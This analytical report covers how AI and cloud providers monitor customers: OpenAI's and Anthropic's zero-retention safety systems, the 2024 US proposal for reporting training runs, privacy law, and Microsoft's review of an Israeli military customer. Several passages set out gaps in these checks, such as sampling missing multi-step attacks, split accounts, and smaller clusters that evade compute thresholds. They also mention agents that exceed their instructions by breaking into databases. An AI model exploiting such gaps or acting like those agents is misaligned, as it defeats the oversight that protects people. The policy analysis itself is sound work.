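Foreign customers also worry about the US CLOUD Act. Congress passed it in 2018, after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. The act requires communications and remote computing companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. The authorities still need a warrant or other legal process, subject to the constitutional limits on searches, and a company can ask a court to consider a conflict with foreign law. The act does not require a company to decrypt data it has no key for.

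Farris raised the CLOUD Act as a particular concern for European organizations because Anthropic is an American company. AWS is American too, so a German company that used Claude through Bedrock was already dealing with a provider subject to the act. From June, the provider also had retained data to hand over.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI also keeps API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default, in logs it uses to look for abuse, but eligible customers can apply for zero retention. The two companies therefore differed mainly over whether those customers could keep zero retention when using the most capable models.

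On August 19, 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, a system intended to make that possible. It looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The system is for businesses, and OpenAI has not changed how it handles data from its consumer plans.

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, explains how the records work. A classifier still checks each interaction. If it refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects the interaction, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored,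 but no copy of the record.

Automated software can then examine related records together. If it finds signs of misuse, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert. The customer investigates using its own records. To appeal a suspension, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

The customer can also control the encryption keys, in which case OpenAI's key alone is not enough to decrypt a record. The automated software still has to read the text to judge it, so the customer's key system must allow decryption during the check. A customer could presumably refuse, but OpenAI would then have little reason to keep supplying the model. A developer that holds its own keys on AWS is in much the same position when it trains a model.

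Convective notes that many compliance teams would not expect "zero retention" to leave a 30-day record of conversations in their own storage. The phrase is accurate if it refers only to what OpenAI keeps, with some exceptions. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review and report. Zero retention also does not cover fine-tuning, in which a customer trains one of OpenAI's models further on its own examples. OpenAI keeps those examples until the customer deletes them, and they are the closest thing it handles to the training data on a rented machine.

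OpenAI's terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It can then store that customer's conversations in encrypted form on its own systems, where staff may not read them unless the law requires it. It can instead keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

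OpenAI began phasing in the system on September 22. It had promised a technical white paper the same month and has since published one, which its current terms cite.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Banks had a large part in the design. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. He said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that eight members worked out who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

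Under the resulting system, the customer can keep its conversations in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. It also detects agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into a database. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team retrieves and investigates the case.

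Businesses can turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, as needed. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its systems. So compute providers do automatically inspect customer content, but only conversations with a model they sell.

Anthropic released the system as a public beta in November, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come, Pogorelec reported. In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible businesses temporary zero retention with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for their internal applications. According to AWS's page on Fable 5 and 5.1, the offer on Bedrock lasts until December 31, 2026.

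The exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim in August that retention was essential. Anthropic may consider large, established companies unlikely to misuse a model, and its classifiers still check each of their requests. But it also cites the theft of business customers' passwords as a reason for monitoring, and a thief could steal those from an exempt company as easily as from any other. Anthropic most likely accepted some extra risk for a few months because it did not want to lose these customers.

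The table compares the two systems when the customer chooses the most private options.

| | OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations? | The customer, for 30 days | The customer |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer; OpenAI's key alone is not enough | The customer |
| What does the check read? | Each interaction, plus stored ones that were flagged or sampled | Each request, plus a rolling window of traffic |
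| What signal leaves? | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the customer | A case without prompts or answers, to the customer |
| Who reviews alerts? | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| Who pays for storage? | Probably the customer, which has to supply it | The customer; Anthropic charges nothing for the system |

Storage should cost little. A bank that exchanges ten billion tokens a day with a model would produce about 40 gigabytes of text daily, or 1.2 terabytes over thirty days. Storing that much would cost about 25 dollars a month at the price used earlier for training checkpoints. Reading it could cost more. If the check read all thirty days of text once a day from another company's data center, and the cloud provider charged 90 dollars for each terabyte that left its network, the bank would pay about 3,240 dollars a month. The model itself would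 cost the bank 1.5 million dollars a month at an assumed five dollars per million tokens, so storing and reading the text would add about 0.2 percent. The bank would probably spend far more on the people who investigate the alerts.

### What the checks could miss

The main technical difference between the systems is how much text they store. OpenAI's keeps only interactions that a classifier has referred or a sampling policy has selected, while Anthropic's keeps a continuous window of traffic. AWS makes the same distinction on Bedrock, where it keeps only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models but all traffic from Fable 5.

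Storing less is better for privacy, but it may weaken detection of the attacks that both companies use to justify their systems. If every step of an attack looks innocent, OpenAI's classifier may flag none of them, and detection then depends on sampling. OpenAI does not state the sampling rate in its announcement or terms. If it sampled one interaction in ten at random, it would record on average one step of a ten-step attack, usually too little to reveal a pattern. It may sample more selectively, for instance by recording everything from an account already under suspicion.

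The announcements also leave out how often each system raises false alarms and how many real attacks it catches. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the companies have given up by not keeping the conversations themselves.

It is also unclear how well either system can connect accounts at different companies. Anthropic justified its original rule partly by citing attacks spread over several accounts. When Anthropic holds all the conversations, it can compare them. If an attacker uses stolen passwords from three companies, and each company stores its own conversations under its own keys, the software may process only a third of the attack at a time. It could compare short summaries from all three, but neither announcement describes this.

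Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief, a dishonest employee or a malfunctioning agent, but badly if the culprit is the customer, who then receives the alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can cut a customer off on that basis, but it would have to do so without reading the evidence. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether it receives a copy of the alerts. Both companies limit zero retention to customers they have approved, which reduces the risk that the customer is the culprit, but small or unknown companies may have to accept ordinary retention.

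As with Amazon's Nitro servers, even customers that meet the conditions have to trust the company that controls the software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes protected hardware as a remedy but names software updates, appeals and security incidents among the difficulties.

Customer-held storage also changes who would receive a court order. If a court again ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs, OpenAI would have an index and a list of alerts for these customers, but no conversations. Investigators who wanted the text would normally have to go to the customer, which could object in court before handing anything over. The CLOUD Act could still reach a European customer's data, because the data is stored with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which are American companies. The customer's best protection would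 be to keep the encryption keys out of those companies' control, but the checking software needs some way to use the keys, and a government might try to obtain the text through that access.

The customer also takes on a legal risk. A bank that used to leave no record of its prompts with the model provider now keeps up to 30 days of them in its own storage, and anyone who sues the bank can ask a court to order it to preserve those records and hand them over.

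## The US proposal to make cloud providers report AI training runs

Anthropic's customers could refuse its retention rule and keep using older models. A government rule is harder to avoid, because it applies to every provider under that government's control. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Part of the rule would have been hard to apply without reading customers' code or data, although the rule did not require companies to do so.

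### What providers would have had to do

The Department of Commerce proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to carry out two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers for attacks and then quickly moving to others, often through resellers that did not record their customers' identities. The order required the department to write a know-your-customer rule, which would make providers verify who their customers are. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the requirement to report AI training runs.

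The proposed rule covered American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition also included managed services, so it probably covered products like Amazon SageMaker. Providers had to make their foreign resellers verify customers and pass on reports of training runs, and cut off any reseller that didn't. The rule did not cover American customers, so providers did not have to report those customers' training runs.

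The proposal gave a provider 15 days to report a training run, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it (Nixon Peabody, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service*, 2024). The report had to disclose that the run existed and identify the customer by name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses (Lisa Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025). Providers already collect nearly all of this for billing.

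The duty arose only if the provider had "knowledge" of the run. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a run, which the department could infer from willful blindness. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives the department's example, in which a foreign corporation proposes to train a large model on a provider's machines and signs an agreement to do so. That case is easy because the customer has told the provider about the run.

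Providers would have needed procedures for spotting such deals, but Lu points out that they had no duty to monitor, search or scan what customers ran. A server design like Amazon's Nitro would probably not have counted as willful blindness. The term usually means avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects, and Amazon removed its administrators' access years before anyone proposed the rule. A provider that told its sales staff to stop asking large customers about their plans would have had a weaker defense. With managed services, the provider may store a model's hyperparameters in a database that no employee has read, and it is unclear whether the company would then "know" how large the model was.

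### Capabilities, computing power and biological data

The proposed rule would have required a report only for a large AI model that might be able to help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* quotes part of the rule's list of such activities, which included data poisoning, choosing targets, spreading disinformation and controlling hacked machines remotely. Developers usually discover what a model can do by testing it after training. A cloud provider would often have had to file its report before the model existed, and would normally have had no right to test it afterwards.

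Commerce planned to publish binding technical conditions and update them as the technology changed, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*. Lu's objection that the rule left open who would judge a model's capabilities, and how, is therefore somewhat overstated. One possible condition was a threshold of computing power, which a provider can estimate from its own records. But with a threshold alone, the rule would have covered every sufficiently large model, whether or not it was good at hacking, and missed small models built for hacking.

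Executive Order 14110 set a default test that applied until the department chose its conditions. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Providers could apply this test easily, but customers could avoid it fairly easily by using a smaller cluster. At the 16-bit peak used earlier, a cluster needs about 100,000 H100 chips to meet the second condition. A developer with 90,000 would fall below that threshold and could still finish a 10^26-operation run in about 38 days at 34 percent of peak.

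The order set the threshold for developers' own reports at 10^26, but at only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The lower threshold would have been much harder for a provider to check. The cloud rule did not include it, but a government that wanted to verify developers' reports would have needed some way to find these smaller runs.

On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^23 operations takes about 82,000 chip-hours, or 38 H100s for 90 days, and costs about 164,000 dollars. That is a thousandth of the cost of a 10^26-operation run, and a large provider must have many customers who spend that much. The bill would be the same whether the model was trained on viral genomes or on recordings of customer-service calls. Even opening a few files might not show whether the training data was "primarily" biological, because that depends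 on the makeup of the whole dataset. The provider could ask the customer, but then, like the government, it would be relying on the customer's answer.

### Objections and the end of the order

Commerce had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21. Respondents said that providers collected no standard set of information about new customers, though most required an email address and a means of payment. Some expected skilled attackers to get around any check, and others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

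Industry still opposed the fuller proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about harm to businesses, users who value privacy and national security. ITIF, a think tank focused on innovation, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but predicted that the proposed solutions would be ineffective.

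Evasion is a serious objection, but a weaker one for large customers. Lu lists stolen identity documents, shell companies, accounts bought from people who have already passed the checks, and large projects split into pieces too small to report. A hacker who needs one server for a week could use any of the first three. Someone ordering $164 million of computing could use a shell company, but could hardly pay with a stolen credit card. Splitting a large training run among several providers would also slow it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

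In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered the proposal's identity checks an important step despite their limits. But they advised Commerce to delay the AI reporting until allies had agreed to matching rules. This seems sensible, since a developer that objected to the US reporting requirement could otherwise rent the same chips from a provider in an allied country.

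Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reporting duty, on January 20, 2025. His own 2021 order still supported the identity checks. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Microsoft was still asking for a know-your-customer mandate in December 2026, which suggests that none had taken effect.

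### Renewed demands in 2026

The reason for such a rule has shifted from hackers toward China. Selling a restricted chip to a Chinese company requires an export license, but letting the company use the same chip over the internet generally does not. In May 2025, however, Commerce warned cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew that a customer based in China would use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

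In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls exports. On November 16, the administration announced further changes to its controls on China's access to chips, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), but it is unclear whether the changes cover rented chips. A December 8 Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), still described Chinese firms' access to American clouds as a growing concern among policymakers.

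In 2023, Egan and Heim made the best case for closing this gap. A government that restricts chip sales has to decide in advance who may own a chip, and cannot easily get it back once it is sold. A cloud provider can limit how many chips a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Egan and Heim proposed a scheme like the one banks use, with identity checks, closer scrutiny of risky customers, continued monitoring and reports to the government. It would apply only above a high threshold of computing power, adjusted over time, to avoid affecting ordinary customers. The scheme could also give officials early warning of a sudden advance in AI, which export controls on hardware do not provide.

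Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published on December 8, makes a similar proposal. Its summary calls for providers to identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk AI capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access, which would make it harder to hide behind a shell company. Providers would also watch for later activity that "indicates compromise, evasion, or serious misuse", keep records and share some information under legal protection. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the checks would be modeled on anti-money-laundering rules and cover intermediaries such as resellers.

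Microsoft is asking for identity checks and activity monitoring. The summary does not call for providers to read customers' code or training data, and it does not specify how they would recognize misuse. Without looking at any content, a provider renting out a machine might notice a login from an unexpected country or a customer dividing its work among several accounts. "Serious misuse" is harder to recognize without seeing the content. Microsoft can check for it more directly when it sells access to a model, because the prompts pass through its own service. KBY Technologies reports that Microsoft already applies checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its platform for selling AI models.

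Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the proposal. A company that already checks its customers would spend less to comply with a mandate than a small rival that doesn't, although Microsoft suggests that large providers should share their tools. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for such a mandate since 2023. He now sees it as added protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot cut off a user who misuses it, but a company that rents chips to that user can. Smith wants Congress to pass a wider AI safety law in the first half of 2027, but KBY Technologies cites reporting that the Trump administration would probably veto bipartisan bills to regulate AI.

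### Limits in US and European privacy law

Two privacy laws would make it difficult for a US regulator to go beyond identity checks and require providers to report what their customers run.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose. They generally may not reveal the data customers store with them unless the customer consents or the government obtains a warrant. They also need consent, legal process or another exception to give records about a customer to the government, although they may give the same records to a private company. Investigators can get a customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses with a subpoena, but they usually need a court order for more detailed records.

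Investigators could therefore already get most of the identifying details in Commerce's proposed report, but only for particular accounts. It is less clear that the department could demand them without a subpoena for every customer above a threshold. Providers might have solved the problem by writing consent to such reports into their contracts, or Congress could have changed the act. No court had to decide the question because the rule never took effect.

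Reporting on a customer's training data would be harder. The act defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and uploaded data probably counts as a communication. A provider that told the government a customer was training a model on DNA sequences would probably be disclosing contents, even if it sent no files. However, the act limits disclosure and does not prevent a provider from looking at the data.

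European law goes further by limiting when a provider may look at personal data. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a processor, such as a cloud provider, may handle personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. An American regulation doesn't meet that exception. If a French company's training data contained personal information, its cloud provider could not search the data merely because Commerce had ordered it to. The company could agree to the search in its contract, but it would need its own lawful reason for allowing it. A processor that breaks these rules can be fined up to two percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

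The Department of Commerce responded to concerns about the GDPR by arguing that the information it wanted was either not protected by the regulation or covered by exemptions. This is plausible for a customer's name and payment details, because the provider collects those for its own purposes rather than as a processor, but it would be a poor defense of searching training data.

### When a provider becomes an agent of the government

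Even if Congress changed the Stored Communications Act, it would still have to respect the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and officials usually need a warrant to look through private papers or files. The amendment does not bind a private company that searches on its own initiative. Lu first asks when a company's search counts as a government search.

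Federal appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company that searches customers' files is acting as a government agent. Some consider whether officials knew of the search and whether the company meant to help them or to serve its own ends. Others ask whether the government compelled the search, whether the company was performing a public function, or whether the two cooperated. Most of the relevant cases concern companies that match customers' files against known images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was therefore not a government agent when it searched. Another court accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reasons for monitoring.

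Lu concludes that the proposed rule would not have turned providers into government agents either, because it would have required them to report only what they already knew. A law requiring them to inspect training data would be different. Providers have no history of such inspections and have designed some of their systems to prevent them, so they could hardly claim to be searching on their own initiative. They could point to contracts that forbid illegal uses of their machines, but Lu doubts that this would be enough if the inspections began only after Congress required them.

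*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which Lu does not discuss, supports this conclusion but also weakens its effect. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads gave their workers under federal rules, but it upheld the warrantless tests because they served public safety rather than ordinary criminal investigation. A government that required inspections of training data would probably make a similar argument, and a court could treat the provider as a government agent and still allow the inspections. The argument might fail, because an archive of trade secrets and personal data reveals far more than a urine sample.

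Lu's argument is also weakened by the fact that the rule Commerce proposed in 2024 concerned foreign customers. It would be stronger against a rule that covered American developers. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that a Mexican citizen could not use the Fourth Amendment to challenge a search of his homes in Mexico. A foreign company whose data is on a server in Virginia has a better claim, because the search takes place in the United States, but in a 2016 surveillance case the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to where the government had collected a foreigner's emails.

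It is also unclear whether an official needs a warrant to open files from a training run that a provider's software has flagged but no employee has reviewed. In similar cases, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that the official conducted a new search by seeing more than the company had. The Fifth and Sixth have allowed officials to confirm what reliable software had already found. Providers could reduce this uncertainty by having employees review the files first, but that would be worse for customers' privacy.

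### Why content has more protection than a bill

The Fourth Amendment protects a person's privacy only where they expect it and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to protect the telephone numbers a man had dialed, because he had conveyed them to the phone company, which recorded them for its own business purposes. Lu considers a customer's compute purchases and usage logs similar to those numbers. A 1974 decision upholding a law that required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions supports this view.

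Lu argues that encrypted training data is different because encrypting it shows that the customer wants it kept private, much as locking a briefcase would. She also relies on newer cases in which the Supreme Court adapted old rules to digital technology. The Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, because phones hold so much information, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it protected location records held by phone companies. Cloud servers can hold even more than phones, and many businesses have little practical choice about using them.

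The Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He said decrypting a message is like translating a foreign language, which the amendment has never prevented the police from doing. Other scholars reply that anyone can learn a language but nobody can work out a good encryption key. They compare the key to a lock because it keeps people out, while a foreign language only makes a text hard to understand.

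Kerr's objection has limited relevance to cloud customers because it concerns messages the government has already obtained lawfully, whereas a regulator would first have to get the data from the provider. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that customers reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a provider, encrypted or not. The most important legal distinction is therefore between content and business records. Encryption strengthens the customer's legal case on Lu's view but not on Kerr's. Either way, if only the customer holds the key, encryption makes the data useless to anyone who seizes it.

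A provider's terms of service could weaken this protection. One federal court held that a customer had consented to Microsoft's search of his files by accepting its terms, and a Minnesota appeals court reached a similar result in a case involving Dropbox. In *Warshak*, the court protected the customer even though the provider's terms allowed it some access to customers' information. Another federal judge found that a vague reference to law enforcement did not amount to consent, but a clear warning that the company would actively help the police did. Kerr argues that the terms should be irrelevant to consent.

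Lu found no clear warning of this kind in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The companies could add one, but if a law required every provider to include it, a developer could not refuse the warning and still rent machines, so a court might doubt that the developer's consent was voluntary.

### Forced decryption as compelled speech

Lu's other main argument concerns the providers' own rights under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts, provided the burden is not too great. A requirement to report that a customer used a certain number of chips for 90 days should pass this test. Courts would be stricter if providers had to report that a customer's model might help hackers, because that is closer to an opinion, especially if the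 provider has never seen the model.

A law might also require providers to build tools that could decrypt customers' data. Lu compares this to the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software to get past the security of a gunman's iPhone. A judge ordered Apple to help, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts decided whether the order compelled speech.

Lu argues that making the major cloud providers write code to defeat their own encryption would force them to express a view of privacy they reject. Courts have held that computer code, including encryption code, can be speech, and the providers' encryption carries out their promise to keep customers' data private. The government would therefore need a compelling reason and a narrow law. Lu treats national security as a compelling reason, but considers a tool that could open every customer's data far too broad when only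 a few customers might be training dangerous models. Those few could also add their own encryption.

Lu's weakest claim is that writing such a tool expresses anything. In *Junger v. Daley*, one of her main precedents, a professor wanted to publish encryption code so that others could read it, whereas a decryption tool on Amazon's internal servers would have no readers. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and Lu acknowledges that several scholars put compelled backdoors in the second group. She replies that a provider's code can do both. But most technical regulations require companies to change products they have made promises about, and it would be surprising if the First Amendment protected all those promises.

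Since 1994, federal law has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police can carry out wiretaps, and no court has struck this down as compelled speech. The law exempts many internet services, though, and does not require a phone company to decrypt a call when it lacks the key. Congress can apparently require a company to build in access for the police, but the 1994 law requires less than a decryption mandate for cloud providers would.

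Lu recommends that governments limit reports to objective measures of computing use, and look to privacy-preserving technology for anything more. She admits that the facts that are easiest to measure may reveal little about danger. Under her proposal, a provider could report a 10^26-operation run from its billing records, but it could not report that a run a thousand times smaller had used viral genomes unless the customer could prove what was in its data without handing it over.

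## Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer, 2025

In 2025, Microsoft twice investigated whether Israel's Ministry of Defense was misusing Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft said it never opened the ministry's files. In May it reported no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, and in September it disabled some of the ministry's services. The dispute was about stored phone calls, not AI training, but a regulator checking a training run for biological data would, like Microsoft, have to work out what kind of data a customer held.

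### The first review

Three months before Microsoft's first statement, the Associated Press examined internal Microsoft figures on the Israeli military. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The military's stored data had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, and it used transcription and translation tools heavily. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls. According to Manila Bulletin (2025), the AP also found internal data linking several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit.

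Microsoft (2025) responded on May 15 that it and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. It said they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It did not mention that it had also not read what the ministry stored on Azure, so a reader could easily have concluded that it had checked everything on its own machines.

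*Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) reports that Microsoft did not publish the outside firm's report or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr of No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group of current and former Microsoft employees, called Microsoft's statement a "PR stunt". Microsoft had fired Nasr in October 2024 after he helped organize an unauthorized vigil. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but said the statement left many questions unanswered.

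### The August reporting

On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. Sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour", and three of them said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes.

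The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The volume is at least plausible for the project their sources described. Standard digital telephone audio takes 64 kilobits per second, so a two-minute call takes up about 0.96 megabytes. A year of such calls, at a million an hour, would require:

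1,000,000 calls × 0.96 megabytes × 8,760 hours ≈ 8,400 terabytes

The storage figure makes the sources' account more believable. But only someone who knew what was in the files could confirm they were phone calls, because a large collection of drone video would take up as much space.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. One intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. The Israeli military first said it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements". It later said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's May statement that it sold the ministry cloud services and AI translation.

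### What the second review used

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consultancy, to find out whether Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken this rule. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some subscriptions, including storage and AI services, that a unit of the ministry used.

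| | First review (May 2025) | Second review (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Employees' concerns and media reports | A detailed allegation about one unit |
| Evidence Microsoft named | Interviews with dozens of employees; documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, among other records |
| Customer's files | Not opened | Not opened |
| Finding | No evidence of a breach | Evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting |
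| Result | No change | Some services disabled |

Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence in the second review included the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Any provider has storage figures from its billing, but a record of AI services can reveal more. Cloud companies charge separately for services such as transcription, so a large transcription bill is good evidence that a customer has a lot of recorded speech. Microsoft has not said which AI services it relied on in its findings. If the unit had run its own transcription software on rented machines, its bill would have revealed as little as a developer's bill for a training run.

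Emails and messages can supply some of the missing information, because customers tell a provider's salespeople and engineers things that usage meters don't record. One leaked document described daily contact between Microsoft and the unit. Under the "knowledge" test in the US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, such conversations could have mattered more than any data on the servers.

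Microsoft has never said that it confirmed the presence of intercepted calls, or whether the second review addressed the claim about airstrikes, which would have been difficult to check from billing records. It suspended service anyway, since a company can end a service on weaker evidence than a court would need to convict someone. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company reviewed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not disclosed any answer from the ministry.

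This procedure makes the customer, which can see its own files, responsible for explaining its activity. A compute provider could likewise ask a developer to account for a suspicious training run, and suspend the service if the answer is unconvincing. The procedure would be hard on an innocent customer that could not explain itself without revealing a secret, such as a drug company with an unpublished dataset.

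### Why the first review missed it

Microsoft did not look at the ministry's files in either review, so its privacy policy doesn't explain why its conclusions differed. A lack of usage data doesn't explain the difference either, because the AP had already reported on Microsoft's internal figures in February.

The May statement focused on whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people, while the August allegation was about storing calls. This may be part of the explanation, but not all of it, because in May Microsoft also cleared the ministry of breaking its terms in general.

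The detail in the August reporting probably mattered more. Dozens of Israeli army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and an investigator with only a general allegation would not have known where to start. The Guardian and its partners identified the unit, the type of file and the country where Microsoft stored most of the data. An investigator could then pull the bills for particular subscriptions and read the emails of the people who had worked on them. Microsoft called the allegations "additional and precise".

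Some employees may also have withheld information from the first review. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) argues that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Microsoft has not confirmed this, though reports of a later inquiry into its Israeli subsidiary make it more plausible.

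Microsoft's reversal depended heavily on journalists' sources. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which was based partly on people outside the company who had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That fairly describes what the intelligence officers knew, but the reporters also had Microsoft's own documents and sources who worked there. Respecting a customer's privacy did not prevent Microsoft from reading its own engineers' emails in May, so the policy of not looking at customers' content explains only part of the failure.

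Microsoft still failed to act for more than three years. Engineers were designing the unit's system by early 2022, and nothing Microsoft has published suggests that it would have acted without the leak. Opening a handful of the files might have settled the question in an afternoon, unless the unit had encrypted them with keys that only it held. But without a tip, Microsoft could have discovered the calls this way only by also sampling the files of a great many innocent customers. The identity checks it called for in December 2026 would not have helped, because it already knew who this customer was.

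### The data leaves and the campaign continues

The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft disabled the services. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites The Guardian's account that the Dutch data center had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the unit's data and that the unit hastily moved the data after the August article. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment.

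Transferring 8,000 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about a week. Microsoft announced its decision 50 days after the article, so a customer with such a connection would have had time to move the data. A regulator that opened a public inquiry into a training run would have the same difficulty, because the developer could move its data and delete the originals before anyone decided whether to examine them. The provider could preserve the data by copying it, but it would then be collecting the customer's content.

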